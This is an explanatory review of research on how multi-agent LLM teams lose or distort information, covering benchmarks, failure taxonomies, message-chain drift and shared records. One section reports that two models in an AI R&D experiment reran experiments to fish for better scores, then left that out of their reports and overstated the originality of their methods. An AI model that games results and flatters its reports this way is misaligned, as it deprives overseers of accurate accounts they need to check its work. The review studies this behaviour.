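Telling one agent in a group of four to disagree raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31% on the same three tasks. An agent told to object may only distract a group that is already pooling its facts well.

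Larger groups also seemed to do worse. GPT-4.1 groups of three were right 51% of the time, and groups of seven only 2%. But groups of different sizes worked on different tasks, the groups of seven had only five tasks, and groups of six did better than groups of five. The trend is plausible, since it also appears in human groups, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of group size.

Training can improve some parts of the problem but not others. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), researchers trained three small models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, to collaborate on HiddenBench and similar tasks. Afterward the agents ignored one another's input less often, but an AI judge flagged 18.5% of conversations for withholding information before training and 18.7% after. The judge rated each conversation as a whole and didn't check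 whether each private fact was shared, so the agents may have shared more facts than these percentages suggest.

### What goes wrong in ordinary teamwork?

HiddenBench arranges the facts to mislead, as Stasser and Titus did. Records of agents doing more ordinary work can show whether similar failures occur when nobody has arranged the facts that way.

Several studies use a list of 14 types of failure that Mert Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. The list groups them into poor system design, failures between agents, and weak checking of results. Failures between agents include withholding information and ignoring another agent's input. The share of failures due to these two types depends on the task and on how much the agents communicate, so it is hard to give one figure.

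*Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applies the list to agents that can consult a stronger model. The most common errors were ignoring another agent's input and checking results incorrectly. Agents fixing software bugs were especially likely to ignore advice if they hadn't chosen when to ask for it. Agents ignored advice much less often on another set of tasks. Better channels alone would not have helped the agents that ignored advice, because they already had the information.

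In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 discussions that ended in a wrong answer, on subjects including medicine, coding and finance. The groups' main trouble was failing to recover from mistakes or to decide well, rather than an isolated mistake in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. Some groups abandoned a correct minority view, which is closer to a loss of seriousness than to a loss of facts. But because the study covered only failures, as disaster inquiries do, its data can't show how often a group listens to a correct minority.

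*AgentAsk* (2025) examined every message between agents in 824 logs and traced most errors to breaches of one principle, that agents should do their own tasks accurately and pass on clear, complete information. An agent can breach this principle by reasoning badly, even if it reports its work perfectly, or by doing good work and passing on only half of it. Only the second kind of breach loses information and would be evidence of structural secrecy.

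A forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) produced something very like March and Simon's uncertainty absorption. In one case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In another, a correct minority view was dropped after other agents criticized it. These two cases show that such failures happen, but not how common they are.

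Agents are sometimes right to withhold information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) classifies failures among agents that act for different people and have private information. For such agents, sharing that information can be the mistake. An agent negotiating for a home buyer, for example, should not tell the seller's agent how much the buyer can afford. A judge who marks every silence as withholding would wrongly count this kind of discretion as lost knowledge.

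### Retelling by machine

Agents often receive another agent's summary instead of the original text. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) describes an experiment in which models repeatedly translated English text into another language and back, and researchers compared each new English version with the first. Errors accumulated. The researchers could reduce the errors, but not eliminate them, by giving stricter instructions and lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's word choices are.

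Doubts seem to be harder to preserve. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) finds that when models rewrite text, changes in how certain it sounds are not just an effect of random word choice. When models repeated the same rewriting task, the change sometimes leveled off and sometimes kept growing in one direction. The leveling off resembles a hierarchy in which everyone has the same training and drops the same caveats, so most of the damage happens at the first step. If the change keeps growing, each extra level makes the report less reliable.

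Agents preserve a message much better when they are told to be accurate. In a 2025 experiment, Liu and colleagues told 15 agents to pass a message along a chain "as accurately as possible", and it survived well. When *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) removed that instruction, the meaning drifted significantly faster. The people in Graeber and colleagues' forecast experiments also did much better with a reminder. Organizations can add a reminder to every agent's prompt more easily than they can get every employee to remember one.

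That study measured meaning with a score for the similarity between two texts. A message can lose the word "not" or its most important caveat and still score high. These chains measure lost or altered information but don't test whether those changes would have led anyone to make a worse decision.

### Single agents and teams

If dividing knowledge does so much harm, one agent might be better than a team. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In independent teams, the agents did not communicate, and a program joined their answers. Centralized teams had a coordinator. In decentralized teams, all the agents debated each other. The table gives each team's change in performance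 relative to a single agent with the same computing budget.

| Task | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% | −50% | −42% |

Teams did well in financial analysis because agents could look into different aspects of a company at the same time. They did badly in Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before. Kim and colleagues observe that a team has to compress what it knows into messages, which could lose some of it. But that doesn't seem to explain their example of a Minecraft task, where all the agents could see the same inventory. Those agents used their limited budget on unnecessary messages. The web research results are stronger evidence of lost knowledge, because teams that could talk did much better than teams that couldn't. But the independent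 teams also had nobody to compare their answers, which could explain their worse results as well as missing facts would.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work came from failures of coordination, not how many more answers were wrong. The share of tasks that failed was about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents. A coordinator that checks the work seems to help, but by less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 suggests.

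In many future teams, each agent may work for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (*Worse Together*, 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated situations, such as sharing a computing budget or ordering food for a group. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some of the gap may come from conflicting wishes rather than ignorance, though the single agent had to deal with them too.

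One of their remedies was to prevent agents from placing a food order until they had read their messages. This fixed more failed orders than running them again did, which suggests that information was being lost. In those cases, the agents had acted without reading information they had already received.

### Do reports to overseers sound too good?

A person who supervises agents usually reads their conclusions, not everything they did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better way of training a language model. The goal was to match a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen. Sol achieved about 15% of the published method's improvement, after adjusting for the extra time Sol's method took. Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

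Both models' reports made the work sound better than it was. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments, which gives random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5's report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both reports also overstated how original their methods were, although the models' own reasoning showed that they had borrowed from existing work.

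Every omission that Owen and Bye describe made the results look better, whereas ordinary summarizing would probably lose some good news too. The transcripts give a stronger reason to doubt that the loss was structural, because both models had recognized that the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In a human employee, this would look more like suppression. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the models were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently.

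This evidence also has little to do with dividing knowledge between agents. Each model reported on its own work, so it had the facts that its report left out, and they were lost between the agent and its overseer.

Two failed projects are not enough to show that AI reports generally make results look better than they were, because a model that has achieved almost nothing has little room to understate its success. A fairer test would include projects that had gone well and check whether the reports left out good results as often as bad ones. But Owen and Bye seem justified in concluding that someone has to check such reports carefully, which reduces the benefit of having an AI do the research.

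Even without bias in the reports, an overseer may hear of too few failures. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that about 75% of failures in agent teams were silent, meaning that the system finished normally but gave a plausible, unusable answer. If a team fails at 200 of 1,000 tasks and 75% of those failures are silent, only 50 produce an error message. An overseer who counts error messages would think the failure rate was 5% instead of 20%. The other 150 failures are not concealed, but the overseer would have to inspect the answers to find them. The failures in the study could have come from lost information or poor reasoning, and the AI judges sometimes disagreed about which failure had occurred.

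### Giving everyone the same record

Teams that build things together can avoid some of these losses by keeping a shared record. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic used agents to write a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively, even though this was a practical task that nobody had designed to mislead them. The solution was a platform with a shared map of the proof, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on and showed agents which pieces were ready to work on.

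In a later experiment, 1,000 agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5.2 produced the proof in 28.7 hours without that platform. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each worked on a separate virtual machine, but they all shared a database and a file store. They used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work. An agent did not need to know everything the others knew, as long as it could look up what it needed.

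The experiment can't show whether the database was responsible for the results, because it had no comparison group of 1,000 agents without the database. The agents also had a newer model, and they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the earlier project. Zhang and colleagues call it a toy experiment.

Mathematics also suits this kind of teamwork unusually well. When an agent finishes a piece of the proof, a computer checks every step, and the finished statement specifies exactly what other agents can rely on. The fish company's services passed on "within limit", which was true but left out the number that mattered. A proved statement leaves out how the agent proved it, but nobody needs that to use the result safely.

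In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. Agents running the older models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by mostly working in their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents prescribed roles or a chief executive made little difference.

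The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents kept to their own files, dividing the work much as departments do, though nobody had told them to. Anthropic did not test whether this made them lose knowledge. Researchers could test it by planting a fault that depends on two agents' files, then comparing how often the team finds it with how often a single agent does when given both files.
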